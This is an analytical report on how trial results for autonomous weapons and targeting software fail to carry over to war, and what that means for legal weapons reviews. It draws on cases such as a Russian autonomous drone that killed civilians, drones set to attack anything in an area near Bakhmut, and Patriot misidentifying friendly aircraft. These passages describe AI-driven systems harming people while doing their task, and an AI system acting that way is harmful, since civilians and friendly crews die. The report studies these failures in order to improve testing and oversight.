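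Accounts also differ on what was new about the strike. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called it the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths of any kind that Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

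A recognition test on stored pictures would probably have missed the failure, because a drone can recognise every propane tank and still fly into a wall. Suppose a drone dives towards a tank at an angle of 20 degrees, and a nine-storey block about 27 metres high stands 60 metres in front of the tank. The drone would be only 22 metres up when it reached the block, so it would hit the building. On an open range, the same dive would hit the tank. If poor obstacle avoidance caused the crash, flights towards a target behind stacked shipping containers, or a simulation with realistic building heights, could have exposed the problem without putting civilians at risk.

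These trials wouldn't have shown who would be beside a building when a drone crashed into it. During an air raid, people shelter beside solid buildings, which are also what a low-flying drone is most likely to hit. To estimate the harm from a crash, testers need to know how residents behave under attack as well as how the drone flies.

A drone that passed every flight test might have killed more people, because it would have reached the propane tanks. Whether the petrol station was a lawful target depended on facts that a "propane tank" label doesn't record, such as whether the station supplied Ukrainian forces.

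Ukraine says Russia had been testing these drones over Zaporizhzhia since May. Three days before the deaths, Zakharchenko (2026) reported in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that Russia had begun to deploy them in large numbers. If the system was still experimental, as the Times reported, Russia was testing it on the city's residents, which no ethics committee would allow. Ukraine's former defence minister says Ukraine has run tests in Russian-occupied Crimea of drones that select their own targets, and nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

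### Weapons for places without civilians

Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that many of these weapons are meant for places with no civilians, such as the open sea or a stretch of front that its residents have left. Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended that states limit the use of autonomous weapons to such situations. If an area contains no civilians, the base-rate problem disappears, because even a weapon that attacks everything it finds will not attack a civilian. Evidence that the area is free of civilians then matters more than evidence about the weapon.

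Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the drone maker Aero Center, described a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut about two years ago in which quadcopters were sent to the front line and switched to a mode that attacked any target in a chosen area. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Castellanos-Jankiewicz quotes him as saying. InternetUA reported that piloted drones later found a couple of dead Russian soldiers. It added that such attacks risk hitting civilians or friendly troops, and that nobody knows how well the drones chose targets compared with pilots.

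The Bakhmut test is very weak evidence about target selection, because even a weapon that attacks anything makes few targeting errors when no protected people are present. Suppose an area holds 40 soldiers, and five residents whom the commander doesn't know about come out of their cellars for water. If the drones are equally likely to attack anyone they find, on average one in nine of the people they attack will be a civilian.

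Restricting a weapon to empty places therefore answers the objection only if someone has checked the area, the area stays empty while the weapon is active, and the weapon stays inside it. Trials can test the last condition well, for example by sending a drone towards the boundary while feeding it false satellite signals and seeing whether it crosses. They can also test the commander's knowledge by hiding a few role-players in an area and asking the surveillance team whether it is empty. Wounded or surrendering soldiers remain protected even where there are no civilians, so the weapon must still either recognise them or not attack people at all.

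Civilian vessels are common even on the open sea. In waters with one warship and 30 fishing boats, only 39 percent of the vessels flagged by a classifier with the error rates from the town example would be warships. Ships are easier to tell apart than people, and many civilian ships broadcast their identity, so a good system should do much better. But crews switch off or fake these broadcasts, and shipwrecked sailors are protected whichever side they fought for.

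The reply is strongest for a weapon that attacks only submerged submarines in deep water. Hardly any civilians travel in submerged submarines, and a crew that wants to surrender can surface so that the boat is no longer a target. The reply is weaker for a drone tested over an empty desert, because nothing in its design stops a commander from sending it to a town.

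## How well have test results held up when conditions changed?

War conditions can differ from trial conditions in three ways, and a drone that moves from an empty desert to a town may face all three at once.

| Change | Example | Can testers correct for it with the results they have? |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs | Snow or a steeper camera angle, after trials with neither | No, they need new tests |
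| New mix | More of the fighting takes place in towns | Yes, if they tested in towns |
| Changed meaning | The army captures enemy tanks and starts using them | No, they first have to learn what changed |

All three are forms of distribution shift. Each picture is an input, and the correct answer, such as "enemy tank", is its label. A new mix changes how often each picture or label occurs. A changed meaning alters the probability of a label given the picture, so the same picture now calls for a different answer. New inputs are cases outside the trial's support, which is the set of cases that could occur in it. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) distinguishes this change in support from the other two kinds of shift.

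### Reweighting a trial

A change in the mix of places where a weapon is used is the easiest to handle. If the weapon fails in 0.1 percent of engagements in open ground and 5 percent of those in towns, testers can find its overall failure rate by multiplying each rate by that place's share of engagements and adding the results.

| | Failure rate | Share of the trial | Share of the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
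| Open ground | 0.1% | 90% | 30% |
| Towns | 5% | 10% | 70% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **0.59%** | **3.53%** |

The weapon fails six times as often in the campaign as in the trial, although it is no worse in either place. The same arithmetic explains why most of the people flagged in the town with few fighters were civilians.

Testers can correct for this by reweighting the runs. Open ground makes up a third as much of the campaign as it did of the trial, and towns make up seven times as much, so each run in open ground counts as a third of a run and each run in a town counts as seven. Reweighting requires separate results for each kind of place, so a buyer who knows only the overall figure of 0.59 percent can't do it.

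The corrected figure is also uncertain, because it depends mostly on the few runs in towns. If the trial had 1,000 runs, 100 were in towns and about five of those failed. Five failures in 100 are consistent with a true failure rate in towns of 1.6 to 11 percent, so the campaign's failure rate could be between about 1.2 and 7.9 percent.

Reweighting can't correct for conditions that a trial left out. If a fifth of the campaign takes place in forests, a fifth in open ground and the rest in towns, but nobody tested the weapon in forests, there are no forest runs to count more heavily. Open ground and towns together contribute 3 percentage points to the failure rate, and the forests could add anything from 0 to 20 points. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) makes the general point mathematically: nobody can estimate from the data how the relation between input and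 label has changed outside the sampled cases. Engineers may be able to narrow the range using physics or experience in similar places, but that evidence comes from outside the trial.

### The 2021 Air Force experiment

Five years ago, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described the best-known example of how new inputs can affect accuracy. An experimental target-recognition program had done well under ideal conditions. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor looking at a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle, and then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its confidence was 90 percent.

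The 90 percent was the program's estimate of its own accuracy, so the two figures don't show that accuracy fell from 90 to 25 percent. Simpson didn't give a measured accuracy for the original conditions or the number of images. He blamed the training data for the poor result. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the experiment can't show which of them caused it.

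The misplaced confidence is arguably more worrying than the errors, because many designs rely on a confidence threshold to stop a doubtful attack. If a drone identified 100 objects with 90 percent confidence, its commander would expect it to make about ten mistakes. If only 25 percent of the identifications were correct, it would make 75, and a threshold of 80 percent would probably have stopped few of them.

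### Radar recognition in new scenes

Recognition software has improved greatly since 2021, but recent tests still show large drops in accuracy when the scene or viewpoint changes. Some of the clearest evidence comes from radar, which can produce images through cloud and at night. For decades researchers tested radar recognition on MSTAR, a set of images of ten military vehicles, and scores eventually reached about 99 percent. Because MSTAR's conditions were too ideal, *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a larger replacement with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes.

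In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network on the two simplest of those scenes, sandstone and bare soil. It identified 96.8 percent of vehicles in held-out images from the same scenes, but only 22.8 percent in images from a factory area, a town and woodland. Random guessing would identify 2.5 percent. A model that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better in the new scenes, identifying 16.8 percent.

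Part of the explanation is that the network had learned the background. When Shaya blanked out the vehicles and trained a network on what remained, it still named the missing vehicle correctly 75.6 percent of the time in the familiar scenes, but only 6.9 percent of the time in the new ones. This is the same problem as the heated tanks in the desert trial, on a much larger scale, and it can arise without anyone making an obvious mistake.

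But the background explains only some of the loss. When Shaya instead blanked out everything except a square around the vehicle, accuracy in the new scenes rose to only 30.8 percent, so a test team that removed the obvious background cues would still have had most of the problem. The separation isn't perfect, because the square still contained some ground.

Accuracy also fell when the radar looked down at angles further from those used in training. In a separate experiment with less training data, Shaya found that average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) explains that even a small change of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect the radar most strongly. This angle changes as a drone dives to attack.

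Adding images of some vehicle types can also make a network worse at recognising the types left out. Shaya gave the network images of most vehicle types at the test angle but withheld them for a few. At a 45-degree gap, it recognised the withheld types 9.0 percent of the time, compared with 22.4 percent when no type had images at that angle. It mostly mistook them for types it knew. If an army photographed enemy tanks from above but not local ambulances, its weapon could likewise mistake the ambulances for tanks.

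These figures can't be read directly as rates of wrong attacks, because the network had to choose among 40 civilian vehicles and confusing two models of lorry counted as an error. A weapon that only had to separate tanks from everything else would have an easier task.

### Cameras at night, in smoke and at other heights

Results from cameras vary much more. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested a general-purpose image model on military vehicles in three public videos from Ukraine. The model classified 81 percent correctly in one video, 88 percent in another and 45 percent in the third, and the researchers linked the differences to video quality. They had only 289 images in all and hadn't tried to build the best possible classifier. Still, a trial using only the two better videos would have greatly overestimated the model's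 accuracy on the third.

In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, another TNO team (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) trained vehicle detectors for heat-sensing cameras, mostly on pictures from drones flying at 40 to 120 metres. The team measured mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more vehicles and raises fewer false alarms. The detectors scored 50.8 out of 100 on a collection that was not used in training but had similar views, and 25.6 on one filmed by drones at 5 to 20 metres.

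The researchers then turned colour photographs from the new collections into artificial heat images and added those to the training data. The scores rose to 60.1 and 38.4. This remedy is encouraging because an army may have colour photographs of a region long before it has heat images, but it requires the army to know where it will use the weapon.

An improvement under familiar conditions may barely carry over to new ones. *SimD3* (2026) describes detectors for small drones in flight. A standard detector scored 0.65 out of 1 on a collection of real images that had also supplied training data, and 0.19 on a different real collection. A modified design raised the first score to 0.82, but the second only to 0.22.

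Darkness caused the most extreme loss. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested software that finds missing people in drone pictures. On 300 real night images, the software found 2 of the 759 people present. In one of the two picture collections, simulated rain reduced the number of people the detectors found by at most 11 percent. Simulated smoke and dust reduced contrast by nearly the same amount, but one detector found 39 percent of people in smoke and 6 percent in dust, so testers can't assume that results from smoke will hold in dust.

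Rescue software differs from weapon software, and a heat-sensing camera should do far better at night. But Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that this failure gives no warning, because a picture with no detections looks the same whether the ground is empty or the software has missed the people on it. This would be especially dangerous in a weapon that holds fire when it detects bystanders, because it could fire on people it had missed and its log would still show a clear area and a correct decision.

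The American military uses Maven to help analysts find targets. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. Maven has had more than two years of development since then, so these figures may no longer hold.

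These results show that a high score under familiar conditions gives little indication of how far the score will fall elsewhere. They don't give testers a standard discount to apply to range scores, because researchers who study distribution shift tend to choose changes they expect to lower scores, and recognition is only one part of a weapon's performance. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the American think tank CNAS, warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. For example, halving a drone's detection score could halve its hits, or make hardly any difference if it gets several looks at each target.

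### When the place stays the same but its meaning changes

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. At least 168 people died, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Air Force Times. The building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound but was walled off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016. Sources briefed on the investigation's early findings told CNN that the American military had based the coordinates on outdated intelligence. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, US investigators considered American forces likely responsible, and a replacement for the military's ageing target database is years behind schedule.

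The Tomahawk wasn't an autonomous weapon, and former military officials blamed people rather than AI for the stale data. The case is relevant because accurate recognition would not have helped. If testers had used the database to score a weapon's ability to find that building, they would have counted a strike on the school as a success, because the database contained the same error as the weapon's instructions. To find the error, someone would have had to compare the database with the place as it was in 2026.

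### The M85 in Lebanon

For older weapons, investigators have sometimes compared trial results with what happened in war. One example is the M85, an Israeli submunition, or small bomb, weighing about 300 grams. One type of artillery shell scatters 49 of them. Each should explode on impact, and if it doesn't, a self-destruct mechanism should set it off. Those that still fail become duds, which can kill civilians long after the fighting ends.

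Norwegian tests of the M85 submunition in 2006 found a dud rate of 1.11 percent, and British commanders who used it in Iraq in 2003 had assumed a rate of 0.74 percent. In *M85* (2007), King, Dullum and Østern examined places in southern Lebanon that Israel had shelled in 2006. At three sites they calculated dud rates of at least 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 percent, roughly ten times the rate in tests.

A bigger trial wouldn't have helped much. King and colleagues report that without the self-destruct mechanism, the Norwegian tests would have left 26 more duds and a dud rate of 1.38 percent, which implies that the testers fired roughly 10,000 submunitions. If the failures were independent, that is enough to estimate the rate under test conditions to within about 0.2 percentage points, whereas the rates in Norway and Lebanon differed by about 9 points.

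The conditions in Norway seem to have made the weapon look more reliable in at least two ways. Hard ground suited the impact fuse, so few submunitions needed the self-destruct mechanism. The Norwegian guns also couldn't use the strongest propellant charge available to some other armies. A stronger charge makes the shell spin faster, which puts more stress on the submunitions, and the dud rate had already reached 1.47 percent at the strongest charge the Norwegians fired. The ground in Lebanon was mostly hard too, though, so soft soil can't account for the difference.

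The Lebanese figures are open to dispute. Israel didn't release its firing data, so the researchers had to estimate the number of shells from traces on the ground. Clearance teams also heard only about places where someone had found duds, which skews the measured dud rate upward. That skew is probably too small to explain the result. If each submunition has an independent 1 percent chance of failing, about 39 percent of shells leave at least one dud, and those shells have an average dud rate of 2.6 percent. Selection could therefore raise the measured rate from 1 percent to 2.6 percent, but not to 10 percent unless duds were concentrated in a few bad shells.

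Another clearance organisation estimated a failure rate of 1.5 to 3 percent at a different site, but its search was limited and it expected to have missed some failed submunitions. King and colleagues' figures, however, would have been higher if they had included shells that failed to open properly. Norwegian People's Aid, which published the study, rejects claims that any submunition can achieve a 1 percent failure rate in combat. Its position goes further than this evidence, which covers one type of submunition and comes mostly from one war.

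Like cheap attack drones, submunitions are light, and armies use them in large numbers. But an M85 doesn't choose a target. When it fails, the fault is mechanical and leaves a dud that someone can find and count, whereas a drone that attacks the wrong lorry leaves much the same wreck as one that attacks the right one. The M85 shows that a large, careful trial can be wrong by a factor of ten. There is no reason to expect the same factor in trials of target selection, where the error could be larger or smaller and would be much harder to measure.

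### Patriot in 2003

Patriot, an American air-defence system, is closer to an autonomous weapon because its software classifies objects in the air and recommends what to shoot. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Patriot units shot down both aircraft, killing three crew members. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American units, so these two made up 18 percent of the total.

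Patriot performed well against the ballistic missiles it was there to stop. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine that threatened its assigned areas. Eight of the engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did too. The board noted that the missiles were relatively slow, but called the overall result a substantial success.

Patriot's trouble in Iraq came from the ratio of friendly aircraft to missiles. Its largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, but only nine missiles arrived in a month in which the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon test director, said that almost any aircraft in Iraqi skies had to be American or British. Patriot shot down two friendly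 aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. By the rule of three, testers would have needed about 60,000 flights without an error to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence.

But trials had found the fault. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests before the war had shown Patriot misclassifying objects. Developers didn't fully correct the problem, and the information didn't reach operator training, where crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. The Defense Science Board wrote that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many exercises, and that it was puzzled nobody had properly fixed it.

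Like the V-BAT drone's success against jamming, this is a documented case of trials predicting combat well. The tests predicted the kind of error that would occur, but not how often. The error still happened because the people who could have acted on the results mostly didn't.

The same thing nearly happened again in 2006, when the Army tested revised software. Hawley's team saw "all-too-frequent" friendly-fire incidents and conditions that lead to them, but the request to release the software mostly did not address these problems with operators and training. In 2015, DOT&E was still asking the Army to test Patriot in exercises with large numbers of different aircraft types, which would have come closer to the mix of aircraft in Iraq.

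Unlike an autonomous weapon, Patriot has a crew that can refuse to fire, although the crew in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds to decide. Identification is also easier for Patriot in one respect, because friendly military aircraft carry equipment that responds to an electronic challenge, while people on the ground carry nothing comparable.

### Combat as the test

An army can avoid all these differences by testing a weapon in the war where it means to use it. The trial near Bakhmut in 2024 did this but produced almost no data. It involved only ten quadcopters, set to attack anything they found, and reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described the trial at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?*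 (2026) repeats his account with the caution "if true".

If the account is accurate, the trial showed that such drones could reach the front and kill without an operator, but it provides much less evidence of how reliably they do so. If two different drones killed the two soldiers, two of the ten succeeded, and the true success rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent.

The evidence about wrong targets is weaker still. Even if both people killed were lawful targets, two deaths are too few to rule out that as many as 78 percent of the people such drones kill would be unlawful targets. AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that the drones had no video feed or other link, and that the company hasn't repeated the trial. The other eight drones may have crashed, found nobody or attacked something that no one recorded. Soldiers in the area were also dying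 in other ways, so the two deaths may have had another cause.

Everyday experience at the front may be more informative than this one trial, even without exact figures. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said in the Air Force Times report that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. This admission is more believable because he has an interest in selling drones. He also said the company leaves the final decision to an operator to protect civilians.

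### A gun bought to shoot down drones

Conditions can also change because a weapon's owner finds a new use for it. TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (July 2026) reported that the US Marine Corps had chosen the Bullfrog, a robotic machine gun, for a vehicle-mounted anti-drone system. The first contract is for a prototype. The gun finds, identifies and tracks targets by itself, but an operator must approve each shot. Its maker, Allen Control Systems, markets it for use against drones, but the company's footage shows it switching to targets on the ground. TechSpot saw no software safeguard that would stop it from tracking people.

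The Bullfrog is not an autonomous weapon as long as the operator approves every shot. There is no public evidence that the Marines plan to use it against people, and they may have tested it more widely than they have said. But if its trials covered only drones, they would be very weak evidence of how it would perform against ground targets, because all three kinds of change would occur together. A drone in the sky is a small object on a plain background, while a person on the ground may be half hidden by a wall. Many of the objects in the air near a base under attack may be hostile, but most people in a nearby town are not. An unknown drone flying towards the base is probably a threat, but a person running towards the base may be looking for shelter.

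The operator's approval is a real safeguard, but operators who have watched the gun correctly pick out a hundred drones may come to trust it, as Patriot crews trusted their software. A good record against drones gives them no reason to trust it to pick out people correctly.

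## How do legal weapons reviews use trial results?

In a legal weapons review, a state checks, before it uses a weapon, whether that use would break international law. If an army wanted to use a gun like the Bullfrog against people, its lawyers would have to decide in the review whether trials against drones were enough evidence. Reviewers mostly work from reports of trials they didn't run, so they need to know what a trial left out as well as how the weapon scored.

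### Who has to review weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The duty covers weapons a state buys as well as those it develops. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but it has no inspectors, doesn't prescribe a method of review and doesn't require states to publish the results.

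The United States signed the protocol in 1977 but never ratified it, so Article 36 doesn't bind it. Even so, the Pentagon has required legal reviews since 1974. Customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined, also bans weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or are inherently indiscriminate, and a review is the obvious way to find out whether the ban covers a new weapon. Ford, a US Army lawyer, gives a practical reason for reviews in *Autonomous Weapons and International Law* (2017), writing that commanders should demand assurance that a weapon will work lawfully and as specified before they use it in combat.

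Joining the protocol doesn't guarantee that a state reviews its weapons. Ukraine's delegate told the United Nations expert group in its last week of talks that some parties have no review procedure, while some states outside the protocol have effective ones, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Nobody keeps an official count of the states that carry out reviews, but estimates over the past decade have mostly been around 20 or fewer.

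### The steps of a review

Reviewers look at the weapon itself and at how the military normally expects to use it, but they don't have to foresee every misuse. A review has roughly four steps, and test data matter more in the later ones.

1. **Specific bans.** The reviewer checks whether a treaty that binds the state bans this type of weapon. Britain and Australia have joined the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions and the United States hasn't, so a shell could pass review in Washington and fail it in London. The convention exempts shells with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other things, each one weighs more than 4 kilograms and is designed to detect and engage a single target. A trial in which the submunitions often picked the wrong object arguably wouldn't remove the exemption, because it depends on the design.
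2. **Unnecessary suffering.** The reviewer compares the injuries a weapon causes with its military purpose. Typical evidence comes from firing bullets into blocks of gelatine or measuring the fragments from a warhead. A weapon's targeting software makes little difference here.
3. **Indiscriminate effects.** The law bans weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military objective and weapons whose effects nobody can limit. The reviewer needs to know how far shots scatter and how many fail to explode. The M85, with a dud rate in Lebanon about ten times the rate in tests, is a warning against taking such figures straight from a range.
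4. **Conditions of use.** Most weapons are lawful in some circumstances and unlawful in others. The reviewer can therefore approve a weapon for the places, times, targets and surroundings that the evidence covers, and exclude the rest.

### What autonomy changes

The reviewer of an ordinary bomb asks whether people can use it lawfully. Tests show where the bomb lands and how far its fragments fly, and the commander and pilot decide for each attack whether the target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. In an autonomous weapon, software makes part of that decision, so the reviewer must also ask whether the weapon's target selection complies with these rules in the conditions where the army plans to use it. The reviewer can't determine this from design documents if the software has learned from examples, and so depends on trials.

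Ford doubts that autonomy alone would often make a weapon unlawful everywhere, and the classifier's results support this. It was right about 95 percent of the people it flagged on a range, but only 28 percent of those it flagged in a town. That is a reason to keep it out of towns, but it isn't inherently indiscriminate, because there may be places where an army could use it lawfully. For autonomous weapons, then, test results will probably matter most in the fourth step of the review.

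Ford gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that attacks radars. If tests found that it could tell military from civilian objects 98 percent of the time in dry, sunny weather, Ford argues, that figure would be relevant only to dry, sunny weather. The principle is sound, and it applies more strongly to a drone that relies on a camera. Weather is an odd choice of example for the Harpy because the weapon detects radio signals, and a new kind of civilian radar would probably cause more errors than rain would.

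American policy also gives trials a role in human control. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct control, such as an operator's power to override a machine, from indirect control, which is the trust people can have in its performance. The US delegation to the United Nations expert group has argued that an operator who approves strikes by reflexively pressing a button exercises little judgement, and that people can instead exercise it through automation. If so, testing is part of how people control the weapon, and a misleading trial weakens their control even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

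### From a test report to a legal opinion

Suppose the maker of the armour-hunting drone sends an army's lawyers this report:

- The drone made 200 passes over tanks and dived on 184 of them.
- It made 200 passes over civilian vehicles, ten over each of 20 cars, lorries and tractors, and dived on none.
- It flew towards the edge of its search area 40 times and always turned back.
- In a separate test, the warhead's fragments were dangerous up to 35 metres away.
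- All the flights took place over open ground in dry daylight.

A lawyer in a hurry might turn this into an opinion with six claims, none of which the numbers fully support.

| Claim in the draft opinion | Evidence in the report | Unsupported inference |
|---|---|---|
| The drone finds enemy tanks | 184 dives in 200 passes | That the tanks it attacks will be the enemy's |
| It doesn't attack civilian vehicles | No dives in 200 passes | That the error rate is zero |
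| It distinguishes lawful targets from protected people and objects | It told tanks from cars, lorries and tractors | That it would spare an armoured ambulance or a surrendering crew |
| It does so wherever the army will use it | Flights over open ground in dry daylight | That results carry over to woods, villages, rain or night |
| Commanders can confine it to an area | 40 successful turns | That it would turn back if its satellite signals were false |
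| Its attacks will be proportionate | Fragments dangerous up to 35 metres away | Anything about who will be within 35 metres, or what the attack is worth |

The claim about civilian vehicles appears to be the best supported, but its 200 passes were not independent, because the drone flew over each vehicle ten times. Independent passes would support an error rate below 1.5 percent. With a correlation of 0.2 between passes over the same vehicle, the 200 passes provide only as much evidence as about 71 independent ones, and the error rate could be as high as 4.2 percent. The 40 turns are weaker evidence, since even 40 independent successes are consistent with a failure rate of about 7 percent.

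The protocol gives no acceptable error rate, so the lawyer can't look up whether 4.2 percent is lawful, but they can limit how often the drone could make the error. If it inspects 50 civilian vehicles on a mission, an error rate of 4.2 percent would mean about two wrong attacks. If it inspects no more than two, the chance of any wrong attack is at most about 8 percent. A commander can weigh that risk against the value of the target, and may still find it too high.

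A better opinion would approve one version of the software for attacks on the tested types of tank, over open ground in daylight and dry weather, where surveillance has found almost no civilian vehicles and no friendly or medical ones. It would exclude woods, villages and night attacks until trials had covered them. But a tank crew can surrender anywhere, so limits on location don't address the risk of attacking a crew that is surrendering. For that, the lawyer would have to ask for more trials or require an operator who can see the target and call off the dive.

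An army might well decide that a drone with so many restrictions is hardly worth buying. Lawyers who work for the same ministry as the buyers will feel some pressure to conclude more from the trial results than the results support, which is a reason to write down each inference separately.

### American, British and Australian practice

In the United States, each armed service's lawyers review its own weapons. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, the Pentagon requires one legal review before formal development and another before fielding. Ford, a lawyer, recommends further periodic reviews based on how the weapon works in use. He also recommends that reviewers state the circumstances for which they approved a weapon, specify what the person and the machine each do, and have enough technical expertise, either themselves or through colleagues, to understand the test results. There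 is no public record of how closely American reviews follow these recommendations.

In Britain, military lawyers carry out the reviews for the Ministry of Defence. The British delegate told the expert group in September 2026 that testing should include simulations only "when necessary", since there may be other ways to establish how a weapon will perform. That is reasonable for a simple weapon. For software that has learned to recognise targets, the main alternative is live trials, which cost more and can't include most of the dangerous cases. A reviewer who doesn't use simulation for such software should probably have to explain why.

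Australia has put unusual effort into working out how to review autonomous weapons. *Weapons* (barnoldlaw, 2024), a law blog, reports that the Australian Defence Force's Directorate of Operations and International Law held an expert meeting on such reviews in Sydney in April 2024, a year after the first. Government and non-government experts from eight states attended. In the 2026 talks, Australia's delegate supported a reference to realistic simulations and said a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. Unlike Britain's position, Australia's ties the amount of evidence to what the weapon's user needs to know.

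No government seems to have published a legal review of an autonomous weapon. This secrecy is understandable, because a review that lists where a drone fails would be useful to the enemy. But it also hides careless reviews and failures to do a review at all. A paragraph in the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS encourages states to exchange "relevant practices" voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Britain considers this exchange the most valuable part of the paragraph because it could build confidence in other states' standards. Even so, a state could describe its entire review procedure without revealing whether any weapon had ever failed it.

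The campaign group Article 36, named after the provision, has looked at other kinds of regulation with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. The ideas they drew from these include publishing some results, involving independent bodies in enforcement and reopening a review when new evidence of harm appears. Reopening reviews would have mattered for the M85 if a state had approved it because of its low dud rate in tests.

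### Relying on the maker's data

Few states could produce all the evidence themselves. Boulanin's *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (2015) notes that these assessments need substantial technical and financial resources, and that states could cut the cost of testing by cooperating and sharing information. A small country that buys a drone abroad will often depend on the maker's trials, and perhaps on a legal review by the maker or the exporting state.

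The lawyer Lauren Sanders interviewed Damian Copeland for *Legal review of autonomous weapons*, an episode of the podcast Law and the Future of War. The questions listed for the episode included whether states can accept a developer's review without checking it. Copeland has served in the Australian Defence Force, chaired the 2024 Sydney meeting and is a director of a legal practice that reviews new weapons, so he knows the work well and has a commercial interest in it.

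A developer's review has two weaknesses even if the developer is honest. The exporting state may have joined different treaties from the buyer, as the cluster munition example shows. It may also have tested the weapon in conditions quite unlike the buyer's. A drone that spared every lorry in trials in Arizona may never have been tested around the three-wheeled taxis or ox carts on the buyer's roads.

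A buyer can learn a lot from its own small trial, because disproving a low error rate takes far fewer runs than establishing one. Suppose the maker reports an error rate below 0.1 percent, and the buyer flies the drone past 60 local vehicles that it shouldn't attack. If the drone makes no errors, the trial shows only that the rate is below about 5 percent. But if it dives on two of the vehicles, the maker's figure almost certainly doesn't hold under local conditions, since a drone with an error rate of 0.1 percent would make two or more errors in only about one in 600 such trials.

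To go further, the buyer needs the maker's raw records and some account of its training data. The buyer has the most power to demand these before signing the contract. In a note for a side event listed by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute similarly described procurement as the stage at which states set requirements for how people and machines interact, conduct legal reviews and check that systems work.

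### When does an update need a new review?

The evidence in a review also goes out of date when the software changes. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and an army has to update its software because its sensors no longer recognise the tanks as military objectives. Symposium participants asked at what point such changes need a new legal review, given that armies may have to make them within hours.

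This update restores an ability that lawyers have already approved, but it may also make the drone more likely to attack a farm lorry carrying tyres, because the software has learned to associate piles of tyres with tanks. Testers have to check for that too.

Under the December 2025 draft, states should review modifications that have a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the expert group in March, asked delegates to delete "significant" because the word invited lenient readings. Britain instead proposed "material", a term more familiar to weapons reviewers. On 3 September the group's chair said the new draft used "material" throughout for clarity, according to a United Nations transcript.

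Without the word "material", the rule would require a review of every update that affects targeting. That would be safer in principle, but an army that updates its drones every few hours would probably ignore the rule or sign off on updates without examining them. Keeping "material" is more workable, though the word doesn't set a threshold. One sensible reading is that an update is material if it could change an answer or a condition in the last review.

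Reviewers need to compare each update with the version that lawyers last reviewed. Suppose trials show that this version's error rate is below 1 percent, and each of the next ten updates adds no more than 0.1 percentage points. No single update would look like a material change from the one before it, but together they could raise the error rate to almost 2 percent.

Weapons that keep learning during use are harder still to review, because no engineer decides when the software changes. Ford suggests that reviewers ask whether a weapon learns in the field and whether all weapons of the same type have had the same training. If a hundred drones each learn from their own flights, a trial of one becomes less and less useful for predicting how the other ninety-nine will behave. The December draft partly addresses this with a provision that states should ensure a weapon can't significantly modify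 its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time learning. Learning could still change what a drone recognises as a tank without breaching that limit.

### Are rigorous reviews enough?

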